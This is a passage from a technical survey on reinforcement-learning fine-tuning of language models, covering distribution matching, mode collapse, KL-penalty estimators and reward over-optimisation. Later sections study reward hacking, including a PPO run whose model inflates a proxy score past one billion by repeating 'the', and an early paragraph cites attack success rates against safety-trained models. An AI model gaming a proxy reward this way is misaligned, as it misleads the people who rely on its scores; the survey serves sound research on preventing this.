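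GFlowRL instead estimates log Z by averaging r(y)/β + log π0(y) − log π(y) over a group of responses to the same prompt. This quantity is RLHF's net score divided by β. Before the adjustments for length and outliers, each response's error is therefore the group's average of this quantity minus the response's own value. The resulting update is the KL-penalised policy gradient with the group average as its baseline. The method began as an alternative to reward maximisation, but this update is a standard form of it, as the identity between the two would suggest.

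A 14-billion-parameter model trained with GFlowRL reached a rating of 2048 on Codeforces, a programming contest site. Training also remained stable on models of up to 235 billion parameters that use only part of the network for each token, whereas FlowRL failed to converge on these models. In tests of attacks on safety-trained models, GFlowRL's first attempt succeeded on 82.5% of prompts in one benchmark and 79.5% in another. These results show that the method is stable and accurate, but they don't measure the diversity of its outputs.

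*Beyond Mode Collapse* proposes Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO), which compares a target share with the model's share for each response in a sampled group. The target share is proportional to exp(r/α), where r is the response's reward. The model's share is proportional to the exponential of the response's average log probability per token. DMPO adds the mean squared difference between these shares to the ordinary GRPO loss. The target leaves out the base model, so responses with equal rewards should end up with the same average log probability per token. This target is closer to MARA's than to the tilted distribution.

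The paper claims that perfect matching makes the model sample responses in proportion to exp(r/α). Averaging log-probabilities over tokens makes this false. If two responses of 400 tokens have rewards that differ by 0.1, and α = 1, matching the shares requires an average probability ratio of e^0.1 per token. The ratio between the whole responses is then e⁴⁰ instead of the e^0.1 that the claim implies.

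The main tests were optimisation puzzles, such as finding a short route through a set of cities. Each solution was scored on its quality relative to a conventional solver's, and invalid solutions scored zero. On puzzles in text, DMPO scored 43.9% and GRPO 40.1%. On puzzles shown as images, DMPO scored 43.1%. Across six mathematics tests, DMPO averaged 44.5%, GRPO 42.5% and FlowRL 40.2%. FlowRL scored higher than GRPO in its own paper, but that paper used a different base model and training data.

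On the image puzzles, the matching term without the GRPO loss scored 38.5%, about the same as GRPO's 38.4%. The improvement came only from combining the two. Finding good solutions is also weak evidence that a model's solutions are varied. The model trained with DMPO had lower entropy than the one trained with GRPO, meaning its choices were less random. The paper interprets this as "structured diversity".

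**Inverse probability scaling.** Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, put the blame on the expected reward itself. Suppose each outcome has its own adjustable parameter and there is no penalty. They show that the log ratio of two outcomes' probabilities then changes at the rate

p₁·a₁ − p₂·a₂

where p is an outcome's probability and a is its reward minus the current average. B and C have the same a, so the more common B pulls ahead, as it did under plain reward maximisation. Sinha and colleagues go on to claim that KL regularisation can't prevent this collapse. That doesn't follow, because the penalised optimum keeps B and C at two to one. The drift also slows down as bad answers disappear, since a approaches zero for every outcome that remains.

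The correction divides each reward by the outcome's frequency in the group. If a group of eight contains four Bs, two Cs and two As, each B's reward becomes 1/0.5 = 2 and each C's becomes 1/0.25 = 4. B and C then each total 8, so B no longer has an advantage. In the idealised setting, the outcomes' probabilities become proportional to their rewards.

Sinha and colleagues divide the reward by the model's own probability, as Distributional Policy Gradients does. Their expected update is Σ r(o)·∇log p(o), summed over outcomes o, which is the forward KL gradient towards a target proportional to r. They have therefore changed both the target and the divergence.

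A target proportional to the reward suits rewards with a meaningful zero. The zero point of a Bradley–Terry reward model is arbitrary, and adding 10 to all four scores in the example would change the target from 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% to an almost even split, with the unhelpful A at 23%. The method also needs a rule for which responses count as the same outcome. If the outcome is the final answer to a mathematics problem, all correct solutions count as one, so the method does nothing to preserve different ways of reaching the answer.

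The grid task has several equally good peaks. GRPO and FlowRL converged on one, while inverse probability scaling found them all. In the four-dimensional version, the errors were much closer, at 0.00037 and 0.00052. The error measures the distance from a target proportional to the reward, which neither baseline is designed to match.

### Is the divergence or the target to blame?

*Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes collapse to the reverse KL, which it describes as reinforcing the first good solution that training finds. GFlowRL is based on the opposite view, that minimising the reverse KL to a suitable target leads a model to cover all the good solutions. GX-Chen and colleagues agree that minimising the reverse KL can do this if the model is flexible enough, and they attribute collapse to the target instead.

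*Beyond Mode Collapse* partly supports their argument. It treats GRPO as a limiting case in which the target puts all its probability on the highest-reward response. Minimising the forward KL to that target would produce the same collapsed model. The direction of the KL could matter only if several responses tied for the highest reward, or if training fell short of the target.

To separate the two explanations, an experiment must change either the target or the divergence and keep the other fixed. The task with the integers 1 and 2 does this. In the runs with a reverse KL penalty, MARA changed only the rewards, and therefore the target, and recovered much of the lost variety. Reverse KL alone is therefore not enough to cause collapse. However, the task is very small, and the model could easily sample both answers from the start. The chat experiment has the same design, but its reverse KL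 result is too close to the baseline to settle much.

In the experiments described in the previous section, Go and colleagues instead kept the target fixed and changed the divergence. Variety changed there too, at least in training that stopped before the model reached the target. Both explanations therefore have some support, but they apply to different failures. A poor target limits the variety of a model that matches it, while the divergence affects how a model that hasn't matched the target differs from it.

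The comparisons between DMPO and GRPO don't separate the explanations, because DMPO removes the base model from the target, uses a squared error and adds a second term to the loss. A cleaner test would match the same group target with each direction of the KL, but the reported variants use only the squared error and the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Inverse probability scaling changes the target and the divergence together. Its grid task is also ambiguous because every attempt starts in the same corner, so an untrained model probably reaches some peaks more often than others, and a target that preserves this bias would be uneven too. FlowRL also minimises the reverse KL, so its reported gain in diversity is hard to explain if the reverse KL is what reduces diversity, but FlowRL differs from its baselines in too many other ways for the gain to count as a test.

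Some of the collapse in the integer task fits neither explanation well. Most of the ordinary runs that collapsed ended on 1, the answer the base model prefers, which implies that a few ended on 2. With equal rewards, the target keeps the base model's preference for 1, so a run that always answers 2 has moved away from its target. Even a run that always answers 1 favours 1 more than the target does, unless the base model almost never answers 2. Both results could come from chance differences in which answers are sampled during training.

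## Verifiable rewards and targets that move during training

When an automatic check gives rewards of 0 or 1 and developers leave out the KL penalty, the model has no tilted distribution to match. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* that training still targets the model's own distribution over correct answers, so the target moves whenever the model changes.

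### The model conditioned on success

Let ρ be the success rate on a prompt, which with 0/1 rewards equals the expected reward. The target is

π⁺(y) = π(y)·r(y)/ρ

This is the earlier binary filter applied to the current model instead of the base model. Both give the same result at the start of training, when the two models are identical. In the example with responses A to D, the checker accepts only B and C.

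Every correct response is 1/ρ times as probable under π⁺ as under π, so

KL(π⁺‖π) = log(1/ρ) = −log ρ

The divergence is 1.39 at a success rate of 0.25 and zero at a success rate of 1. Minimising it over many prompts means maximising the average of log ρ. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had already proposed this objective because log ρ is the log likelihood of a correct answer. They call it MaxRL.

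Ordinary reward maximisation raises the average of ρ itself. A series connects the two:

log ρ = −(1 − ρ) − (1 − ρ)²/2 − (1 − ρ)³/3 − …

The first term of the series for log ρ is ρ − 1, which is the expected reward minus a constant. Reward maximisation is therefore a first-order approximation of MaxRL, and it is accurate only near ρ = 1. At a success rate of 0.9, the first term is −0.100 and the logarithm is −0.105, but at 0.25 they are −0.75 and −1.39. The later terms matter for hard questions because (1 − ρ)ᵏ is the probability that k independent attempts all fail.

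For a single prompt, ∇log ρ = ∇ρ/ρ, so the gradients of both objectives point in the same direction, but the objectives weight prompts differently. The table gives the factor that multiplies ∇ρ for prompts of different difficulty. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within a group, which for large groups gives a factor of 1/√(ρ(1 − ρ)).

| Success rate | Expected reward | GRPO | MaxRL, 8 samples | MaxRL, unlimited samples |
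|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10.1 | 7.7 | 100 |
| 25% | 1 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 99% | 1 | 10.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In MaxRL, drawing more samples changes the objective as well as reducing the noise in the gradient estimate. The trainer draws N responses and averages ∇log π over the correct ones, dividing by the number of successes instead of by N. The expected value of this average is ∇log ρ if at least one response is correct, and the update is zero if none is. The chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − ρ)ᴺ, so the expected update is that chance times ∇log ρ, which equals the gradient of the first N terms of the series.

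Tajwar and colleagues report that MaxRL outperformed GRPO and RLOO on every model and task they tested. On mathematics, it used repeated attempts up to 20 times more efficiently than GRPO when a perfect checker picked out the correct answers. But with exact gradients and only one prompt, MaxRL would move the model along the same path as reward maximisation, only at a different speed. Any advantage in keeping several correct answers probable must therefore come from how MaxRL balances prompts against each other or from noise in the updates.

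### How much a moving target requires

Unlike a fixed target, π⁺ does not determine how often each correct answer should appear. Models that always answer B, always answer C or split evenly between the two all have a success rate of 1, so KL(π⁺‖π) is zero for all three. Plain reward maximisation also ranks them equally.

A comparison with a fixed target shows what is missing. Let q be the base model's filtered distribution, two thirds B and one third C. On correct answers π = ρ·π⁺, so

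KL(q‖π) = KL(q‖π⁺) − log ρ

Khalifa and colleagues' method minimises the left side when the requirement is absolute. The first term measures how far the proportions of the correct answers have drifted, and the last measures accuracy. With the moving target, only the accuracy term remains. For a model that answers B 90% of the time and C 10% of the time, the drift term is 0.20 and the accuracy term is zero. Huang and colleagues' description is therefore mathematically correct, but as an objective it adds nothing to reward maximisation. In practice, researchers can use it to track π⁺ during training and see whether it changes.

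Developers often use success conditioning, in which they sample from a model, keep the successes, fine-tune on them and repeat. The target stays fixed during each round. Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that each round, if carried out exactly, produces the greatest improvement possible within a limit on the χ² divergence, a measure based on squared relative changes in probability. The data determine the size of that limit. Imitating successes is therefore also a reward-maximising step, even though the trainer only runs supervised fine-tuning.

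What repeated rounds lead to depends on the rewards. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that exact success conditioning converges to the highest expected reward achievable with the actions the initial model sometimes takes. Their method also covers graded rewards between 0 and 1, where each round multiplies a response's probability by its reward and rescales. If one response is one action, k rounds give

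πₖ(y) ∝ π0(y)·r(y)ᵏ

With 0/1 rewards, the first round reaches the filtered distribution and later rounds change nothing. With graded rewards, k rounds weight each response by r(y)ᵏ = exp(k·log r(y)), which gives the tilted distribution for the reward log r with β = 1/k. Each further round is therefore equivalent to weakening a KL penalty, and matching a new target in every round eventually gives the same result as plain reward maximisation. Suppose the original scores in the example, including the mistaken one, become 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The overrated D then makes up 5% of responses after one round, 45% after five and 96% after ten.

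### Why the proportions drift

An ideal update could move the model to any distribution. Huang and colleagues consider the one that maximises expected reward minus a penalty on the forward KL from the current model. As with the penalties in the previous section, responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, so the update raises ρ and leaves π⁺ unchanged.

Real updates differ from this one in two ways. They change network parameters rather than changing probabilities directly, which can favour the more common of two correct answers even when the gradient is exact. They also use a limited number of samples, and Huang and colleagues focus on the resulting noise.

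To isolate the noise, Huang and colleagues study training in which every response earns a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. The expected update is zero because E_π[∇log π] = 0. The parameters therefore form a martingale, a random sequence whose expected next value is always its current value. Individual updates still move the model, and each one starts where the last one left it. The researchers call the cumulative effect variance accumulation.

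Suppose a model answers B two thirds of the time and C one third of the time, and its only parameter is the log odds of B. With a step size of 1 and one sample per update, drawing B raises the log odds by 1/3 and drawing C lowers them by 2/3. B is twice as likely, so the average change is zero. The entropy starts at 0.637, then falls to 0.577 after a B or rises to 0.693 after a C. Its average after one update is 0.616, so the expected entropy falls even though the expected log odds stay the same.

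The general theorem rules out a rise in expected entropy only if entropy is a concave function of the parameters along every possible update, meaning that its graph curves downwards there. In the two-answer model, this holds only while the more common answer has a probability below about 82%. At 90%, expected entropy rises from 0.325 to 0.327 in the same calculation. Huang and colleagues describe a systematic long-term decline, which the theorem supports only if the condition keeps holding. The theorem also assumes plain gradient descent, without the momentum that most language-model training uses.

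Huang and colleagues tested whether entropy falls only because training reinforces responses that are already common. They gave every sample a reward of −1, so that common responses get most of the penalty, which tends to spread the probability out. The average update is still zero, so the theorem still predicts that entropy falls on average. In the two-answer model, entropy now usually rises, but the occasional falls are larger. Sampling B raises it to 0.677 and sampling C lowers it to 0.506, for an average of 0.620.

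The researchers ran this experiment on Qwen3-1.7B-Base with grade-school mathematics questions. As predicted, entropy declined over the long term, with some pronounced drops. The experiment shows that noise alone can reduce variety, although the published settings list only one random seed.

For ordinary reinforcement learning, the evidence is less direct. If noise in the updates is a cause of the decline in entropy, baselines should slow the decline by reducing that noise. Entropy did fall less in runs with baselines, while the final training reward was similar. It is still unclear how much of the remaining decline comes from noise and how much from the uneven effect of exact gradients.

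In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) reached a related result without the condition on entropy. They reduced planning to finding a path through a graph and assumed that the model's next step depends only on its current position and destination. They measured lost diversity as the forward KL from the uniform distribution over valid next steps to the model's distribution. This KL is convex in the model's raw scores, so random zero-mean changes to those scores cannot lower its expected value. Therefore, once the model takes only valid steps, expected diversity cannot increase without a KL penalty.

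In their experiments with a one-layer transformer, the number of distinct correct paths in 100 samples kept falling after accuracy on the training pairs had reached 100%. By the time the model gave only one path per pair, its accuracy on new pairs had started to fall.

The theorem applies to rewards of 1 and 0 with no baseline. Under GRPO, a group of entirely correct responses produces no update, so this source of drift would disappear at 100% accuracy, although the model could already have drifted by then.

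### Preserving variety at a lower cost in accuracy

Wang and colleagues also show what a KL penalty does in their planning model. When training with a penalty of strength β settles, the probability of each next step k is either zero or proportional to

π0(k)·exp(p(k)/β)

where p(k) is the probability that the model ends up with a valid path after taking step k. The penalty preserves some of the base model's variety but also limits accuracy when the base model is poor. Suppose only one step leads to a valid path, and the base model takes it 10% of the time. The trained model takes it 23% of the time at β = 1 and 94% at β = 0.2. In the experiments, stronger penalties likewise gave more distinct paths and lower training accuracy.

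The formula looks like the tilted distribution, but p(k) depends on the current model, so this target also moves during training. The loss also penalises each step only for its own change in probability, not for the later changes it leads to. A stable point therefore need not match the tilted distribution over whole paths. A step whose probability reaches zero stays at zero, because the model never samples it again.

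The conflict with accuracy arises because an ordinary KL penalty discourages any change from the base model, including a shift from wrong answers to right ones. Huang and colleagues separate the two kinds of change by splitting the entropy of the model's responses:

H(π) = h(ρ) + ρ·H(π⁺) + (1 − ρ)·H(π⁻)

Here π⁻ is the model's distribution over wrong answers, and h(ρ) is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability ρ, which is at most 0.69. Suppose the correct answers have an entropy of 20 and the wrong ones 80. Raising accuracy from 25% to 75% then lowers the total entropy from about 66 to 36, even if the correct answers remain just as varied. In Huang and colleagues' runs, wrong answers usually had several times the entropy of correct ones. Falling entropy is therefore weak evidence of collapse unless the models being compared are about equally accurate.

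Their remedy, Conditional KL regularisation (CKL), penalises only changes in the proportions of correct answers:

maximise ρ − β·KL(π⁺‖π0⁺)

where π0⁺ is the base model's distribution over correct answers. The best possible model has a success rate of 1 and the base model's proportions, whatever the value of β above zero. This optimum is the fixed filtered distribution again. CKL thus restores the requirement that the moving target had lost, and it does so without the cost in accuracy of an ordinary penalty.

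To estimate the penalty, the trainer computes log(π(y)/π0(y)) for each correct response in a group and subtracts the average over the correct responses. Suppose the model now answers B 80% of the time and C 20% of the time, and a group contains four Bs and one C. The log ratios are 1.12 for B and 0.43 for C, with an average of 0.99. Each B loses 0.14β from its reward, and the C gains 0.55β. The C gains reward even though both answers are more common than in the base model, because only their relative change matters. If every correct response in the group is a B, all the differences are zero, so CKL cannot bring back an answer that the model has stopped producing.

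Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on competition mathematics with GRPO and compared the two penalties. A strong ordinary penalty severely limited the gain in reward. CKL allowed higher reward while preserving the entropy of the correct answers. In 20-epoch runs, CKL at strength 1 preserved about as much of that entropy as an ordinary penalty at strength 0.3 and gave consistently higher accuracy.

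Training without a penalty gave the best results on test questions similar to the training data, but performance over repeated attempts collapsed on the hardest set, Apex2025. CKL generalised better than the ordinary penalty. The comparison used a single small model with one seed per setting. CKL is designed for 0/1 rewards, and in practice it does not preserve the proportions exactly because all responses share the same network parameters.

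### When the penalty has the wrong gradient

Keeping a KL penalty in the stated objective does not guarantee that training follows it. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, examine two common ways to estimate KL(π‖π0) from a sampled token. With w = π0/π, they are

K1 = −log w

K3 = w − 1 − log w

The average of w over the model's samples is 1, so both estimates have the correct average. K3 is never negative and is usually less noisy. But a correct estimate of the divergence can still produce a wrong estimate of its gradient.

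The full gradient of the expected KL estimate has two terms, as with RLHF's net score. Putting the estimate in the reward, as Ziegler and colleagues did, keeps only the policy-gradient term, while putting it in the loss, as in GRPO, keeps only the term from differentiating the estimate itself.

| Estimate | Where it goes | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | reward | correct | stable |
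| K1 | loss | zero | unstable |
| K3 | reward | wrong | collapse |
| K3 | loss | forward KL for each token | stable |

The term for the change in the K1 estimate averages zero, so trainers can treat the net score as a fixed number. Placing K1 in the loss therefore gives no penalty on average and only adds noise.

K3 in the reward does worse because it penalises a response whether its probability has risen or fallen. Suppose C's probability has fallen from 13% to 1%, and treat the whole response as one token. K1 is −2.6, so subtracting it from the reward helps C recover, whereas K3 is 9.4, so subtracting it makes C rarer still. For one-token responses, the resulting update reduces KL(π‖π0) − KL(π0‖π). The forward KL, KL(π0‖π), has no upper limit, so a model can keep lowering the supposed penalty by making the base model's responses less likely.

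When K3 is used in the loss, its gradient at each token is that of the forward KL, even though the objective is written with the reverse KL. The previous section showed that a forward KL penalty has a different optimum, so a developer who uses GRPO's usual penalty and expects the tilted distribution is wrong about the target.

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics with penalty strengths from 0.05 to 1. With K1 in the loss, Qwen was unstable at some strengths and Llama at all but one. With K3 in the reward, every run collapsed partly or completely. Training was stable with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, and both versions did better with weaker penalties.

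The correct version, K1 in the reward, also produced better models than K3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, its average relative advantage for Qwen was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, it was 16% on mathematics and 4% on the sciences. The wrong gradient may not explain the whole gap, because the same β can restrain a model by different amounts under the forward and reverse KL. However, results for Qwen were similar at β = 0.3 and β = 1.

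Large training runs often save time by generating responses with slightly outdated copies of the model. None of the four versions of the KL penalty then gives the correct gradient for whole responses. On arithmetic puzzles, runs that were unstable without a penalty became stable with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, but remained unstable with the other two versions. A KL penalty can therefore be useful even when training no longer follows the gradient towards the tilted distribution.

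## Over-optimisation when the target is matched exactly

A model that matches the tilted distribution exactly can still be over-optimised, because the target itself depends on the proxy reward. Better training could in principle remove the noisy updates, misplaced penalties and limited network capacity that can keep a model from reaching its target, but it would not change the target.

The identity behind the equivalence gives a way to measure this. Write p_r for the tilted distribution with the proxy reward and p_v for the tilted distribution with the true utility, both at the same β. If training could use the true utility, its objective would be E_π[v] − β·KL(π‖π0), and p_v would be the best possible model. Any other model π falls short of this best score by

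β·KL(π‖p_v)

When training uses the proxy reward, the target is p_r instead. The approximation error is the model's remaining divergence from p_r, which training can reduce to zero. Even at zero, the model still falls short by β·KL(p_r‖p_v). This is the specification error, and more training on the same reward does not reduce it.

### The example as the penalty weakens

The table shows the exact tilted distribution over the four responses A to D at several values of β, using D's mistaken score of 2.

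| | Expected proxy reward | Expected true utility | Share of D | Specification error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.41 | 0.39 | 1% | 0 |
| β = 1 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 4% | 0.05 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 14% | 0.20 |
| β = 0.25 | 1.56 | 0.41 | 58% | 0.94 |
| β = 0.1 | 2.00 | 0.002 | 99.8% | 1.36 |

True utility rises at first because B and C replace the unhelpful A, then falls because D replaces B and C. The specification error grows throughout, even while true utility is rising. At β = 0.5, for example, a target based on the true utility would reach 0.83 instead of 0.72.

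A short calculation shows where the turn comes. Let λ = 1/β, so that a larger λ means a weaker penalty. Differentiating the tilted distribution gives dp*(y)/dλ = p*(y)·(r(y) − E_p*[r]), and therefore

dE_p*[v]/dλ = Cov_p*(v, r)

True utility rises as long as better responses tend to score higher under the current target. With r in place of v, the right side becomes the variance of the proxy reward, which is never negative, so expected proxy reward never falls as the penalty weakens. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) applies the same rule to a tilt over prompts. In the example, the covariance equals the combined share of B and C times the difference between the shares of A and D. True utility therefore peaks when A and D are equally common, at β ≈ 0.49. Below β ≈ 0.24, the target is worse than the base model.

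The curve of true utility can turn more than once even when the true reward is bounded, although Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) claim in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that it turns at most once. Suppose responses with proxy scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 have base probabilities of about 1, 10⁻², 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹², and only those with scores of 1 and 3 are good. As β falls, most of the probability moves from score 0 to 1, then to 2, then to 3, so true utility rises, falls and rises again. The claim holds when true utility first rises and then falls as the proxy score increases, as in the earlier example.

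Reward maximisation with a KL penalty and distribution matching give the same numbers in the table because they have the same optimum at each β. In both, the probability of D approaches 1 as β approaches zero, which is also the result of plain reward maximisation. Treating the optimum as a target makes it clear that each β has its own end point. A model that has reached the target for β = 1 has a true utility of 0.61, and further training with the same reward and penalty should leave it there.

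Training closer to the target can also reduce true utility. At β = 0.1, the base model is far from the target, but its true utility is 0.39 and the target's is only 0.002, so stopping early gives a better model than finishing. At β = 0.25, if the intermediate models happened to be tilted distributions, true utility would peak at 0.72 during training and then fall to 0.41. Matching the target exactly preserves the two-to-one ratio of B to C, but it does not prevent D from replacing both.

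### What determines the size of the specification error

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, bound the specification error using labels on a sample of responses. If ρ is the distribution of the labelled responses, then

β·KL(p_r‖p_v) ≤ C·Var_ρ(v − r)/(2β)

The variance measures how much the reward's error varies across the labelled responses. A constant error doesn't change the target. C measures coverage. It is the largest factor by which p_r, p_v or the tilted distribution for any reward between r and v makes a response more probable than it is under ρ.

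If the labelled responses come from the base model, the variance in the example is 0.04 at every β. But the bound grows from 0.08 at β = 1, where C is 4.3, to 4.6 at β = 0.25, where C is 58, and the actual error grows from 0.05 to 0.94. A reward model that is harmless under a strong penalty can therefore be harmful under a weak one, even though its measured accuracy is the same.

With a very strong penalty, accuracy on the base model's responses is all that matters. Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026), in *Steered Not Stirred*, who study how to steer generative models of images, text and protein structures, show that for large β

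KL(p_v‖p_r) ≈ Var_π0(v − r)/(2β²)

In the example, this approximation gives 0.020 at β = 1, where the exact value is 0.026. At β = 0.25 it gives 0.32 instead of 0.86, because errors on responses that have become much more common count for more.

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) likewise attributes over-optimisation mainly to errors among high-reward responses. In its calculations, a proxy that ranks the top 10% or so of responses correctly but misgrades all the others still comes close to the best achievable win rate at moderate KL.

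Rare errors are less reassuring than they look. Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a simple case in which the base model produces bad outputs with a small total probability ε. Good outputs score 0, and the proxy gives each bad output a score of γ when it deserves −1. Bad outputs make up half of the target when

β = γ/log((1 − ε)/ε)

With γ = 1 and ε = 1%, bad outputs take over at β = 0.22. If bad outputs are one in a million, this happens at β = 0.07. The proxy's mean squared error on the base model's outputs is 10,000 times smaller in the second case, but the penalty can be only three times weaker before bad outputs take over.

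### Heavy-tailed errors and arbitrarily high reward

That calculation holds the size of the error fixed as bad outputs become rarer. If rarer responses can have ever larger errors, rarity may give no protection. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study this possibility in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They write the proxy reward as true utility plus an error, r = v + x, and ask how often the base model's responses have extreme values of each term.

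A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential:

e^(at)·P(r > t) → ∞ as t → ∞, for every a > 0

Otherwise it is light-tailed. Normal distributions are light-tailed, while Student's t-distribution and the lognormal distribution are heavy-tailed.

Kwa and colleagues' first theorem assumes only that the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base model and has a finite mean. It states that some models then have an expected proxy reward as high as one likes and a KL divergence from the base model as close to zero as one likes. To construct one, pick a high threshold t and raise the total probability of responses above it to c/t, for some constant c. These responses score more than t, so they add at least c to the expected reward. If their original probability was q, the divergence is about

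(c/t)·log((c/t)/q)

Suppose P(r > t) = 1/t³ and c = 10. At t = 10,000, responses that the base model gives once in 10¹² attempts now appear once in 1,000. Expected reward rises by about 15, and the divergence is 0.02. At t = 1,000,000, the gain is the same and the divergence is 0.0003. If the tail were exponential instead, with P(r > t) = e⁻ᵗ, the same construction would raise expected reward by about 10 and have a divergence of about 10 at any large t.

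A further theorem applies this construction to language models, since a suitable model can produce any distribution over whole responses. The construction multiplies the probability of every response above the threshold by one factor and the probability of every other response by a second factor.

Kwa and colleagues add the premise that true utility is light-tailed. A model with a very small divergence from π0 can then have only slightly higher true utility than π0. If true utility is normally distributed with standard deviation s, the gain is at most s·√(2·KL), by the formula from the section on the equivalence. That is 0.2 standard deviations at a divergence of 0.02, and 0.02 at a divergence of 0.0003. The proxy reward can therefore be enormous while the model is practically no better than π0, which Kwa and colleagues call "catastrophic Goodhart". The argument does not require the error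 to be independent of the true utility.

The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that other models can score as well or better. They think training with an ordinary penalty is more likely to make reward and divergence both grow without limit, in which case true utility might grow too. They are more pessimistic about training that holds the divergence at a fixed level.

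### A target that does not exist

With a heavy-tailed reward, the equivalence between RLHF and distribution matching breaks down. Counting only the responses that score above t gives a lower bound on the normalising constant:

Z = E_π0[exp(r/β)] ≥ e^(t/β)·P(r > t)

The right side grows without limit as t increases, by the definition of a heavy tail with a = 1/β. Z is therefore infinite at every β, so dividing by it does not give a probability distribution. The penalised objective has no maximum either, since a larger c raises the expected reward while a high enough t keeps the penalty close to zero. Statements of the equivalence often omit the condition that Z is finite, which excludes this case. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) assumes it explicitly.

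Even when the reward has a light tail, the target distribution may exist only for some values of β. If P(r > t) = e⁻ᵗ, the normalising constant Z is finite only for β above 1. Normally distributed rewards have a finite Z at every β.

A real language model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum length, so it has finitely many possible responses and a highest score among them. Z is therefore finite and the tilted distribution exists. Kwa and colleagues note this in a footnote and call a reward "effectively" heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over that range.

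In the finite case, errors can still use up nearly all of a limited divergence. Suppose the true utility of the base model's responses is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1, and one response in a million, independently of its quality, has a proxy reward 1,000 points too high. If the trainer adjusts β until the target has a divergence of 1 from the base model, β is about 86 and these overrated responses make up 9.5% of the target. Expected proxy reward rises by about 95, but true utility rises by only 0.01. With an accurate reward, the same divergence would raise true utility by 1.41.

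Kwa and colleagues produced a similar failure with PPO. They trained Pythia 1B on a proxy reward that added an artificial heavy-tailed error to an ordinary reward model's score, which they treated as the true utility. The error depended on how often the word "the" appeared. The software adjusted the KL penalty to target a fixed divergence, and responses were limited to 256 tokens. The model first wrote reasonable text that used "the" somewhat more than normal. Later its responses repeated "the" a very large number of times, and the proxy reward passed one billion. The researchers note that clipping the rewards would have prevented this.

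A bounded reward can still lead to over-optimisation, as in the example with A to D, where no score exceeds 2. Limiting the reward can also misrepresent what people want. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, where clipping the reward would remove the incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses.

### When errors are light-tailed and independent

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true utility are light-tailed and independent of each other, and true utility has no upper limit, then the expected true utility of the optimal model grows without limit as β approaches zero.

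A simple argument shows why. Independence means that the base model's joint distribution of v and x is a product, f(v)·g(x). The tilt keeps it a product:

f(v)·e^(v/β) · g(x)·e^(x/β), up to a constant

The distribution of true utility under the target is therefore the same as if the reward had been accurate. It shifts upwards as β falls, whatever the errors are, so over-optimisation cannot occur. The argument requires Z to be finite for every β. Kwa and colleagues' definition of a light tail is slightly too broad to guarantee this, because it includes exponential tails, but normal errors satisfy the condition.

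Independent errors still make the target less efficient, because selecting for them increases the divergence. If utility and error are both normal with equal standard deviations, the target gives 71% of the true utility that an accurate reward would give at the same divergence. In the earlier, more extreme case, the errors of 1,000 points were also independent of quality, and β had to be raised to 86 to keep the divergence at 1.

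### Conditioning on a high score

To check whether their results depend on the KL penalty, Kwa and colleagues consider a model that produces only responses with a proxy reward of at least t, in the same relative proportions as the base model. This is a binary filter, so the target distribution exists however heavy the tail is. They again assume that error and utility are independent.

If the error is heavy-tailed in a slightly stricter sense and the utility has a much lighter tail, the expected utility of the accepted responses returns to the base model's average as the threshold t increases. An extreme score then almost always comes from an extreme error, and the error's tail is so flat that a good response is barely more likely than a bad one to pass. If instead the error's tail falls faster than any exponential, expected utility grows without limit, provided utility has no upper limit.

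Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out the case of bounded utility, which includes answers that are simply right or wrong. Suppose 39% of the base model's answers are correct and a correct answer has a utility of 1. As the score becomes extreme, the share of correct answers approaches a limit that depends on the errors:

| Independent error | Limiting share of correct answers |
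|---|---|
| Normal | 100% |
| Laplace, with scale 1 | 63% |
| Student's t | 39% |

If the error has a Laplace distribution, which has an exponential tail on each side, choosing extreme scores has the same effect on true utility as tilting by an accurate reward with β equal to the scale of the error. Raising the threshold then does not increase true utility any further.

With the t-distribution, the filter eventually provides no benefit, even though its divergence from the base model, −log P(r ≥ t), keeps growing. This failure differs from the one in the first theorem, where the divergence was close to zero. Replacing the tilt with a filter therefore does not avoid the problem of heavy-tailed errors.

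### Tests of two reward models

Nobody observes the error directly, so Kwa and colleagues examined the proxy reward instead. If the proxy reward is light-tailed, its error probably is too, because a heavy-tailed error would need another heavy tail to cancel it. They tested two reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B.

They first scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each reward model. The Pythia model's scores were approximately normal. Starling's had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, which they considered ambiguous. They then used Starling to score 16,000 short texts from Llama 2 7B-chat, a more realistic base model than random tokens. These scores looked approximately normal.

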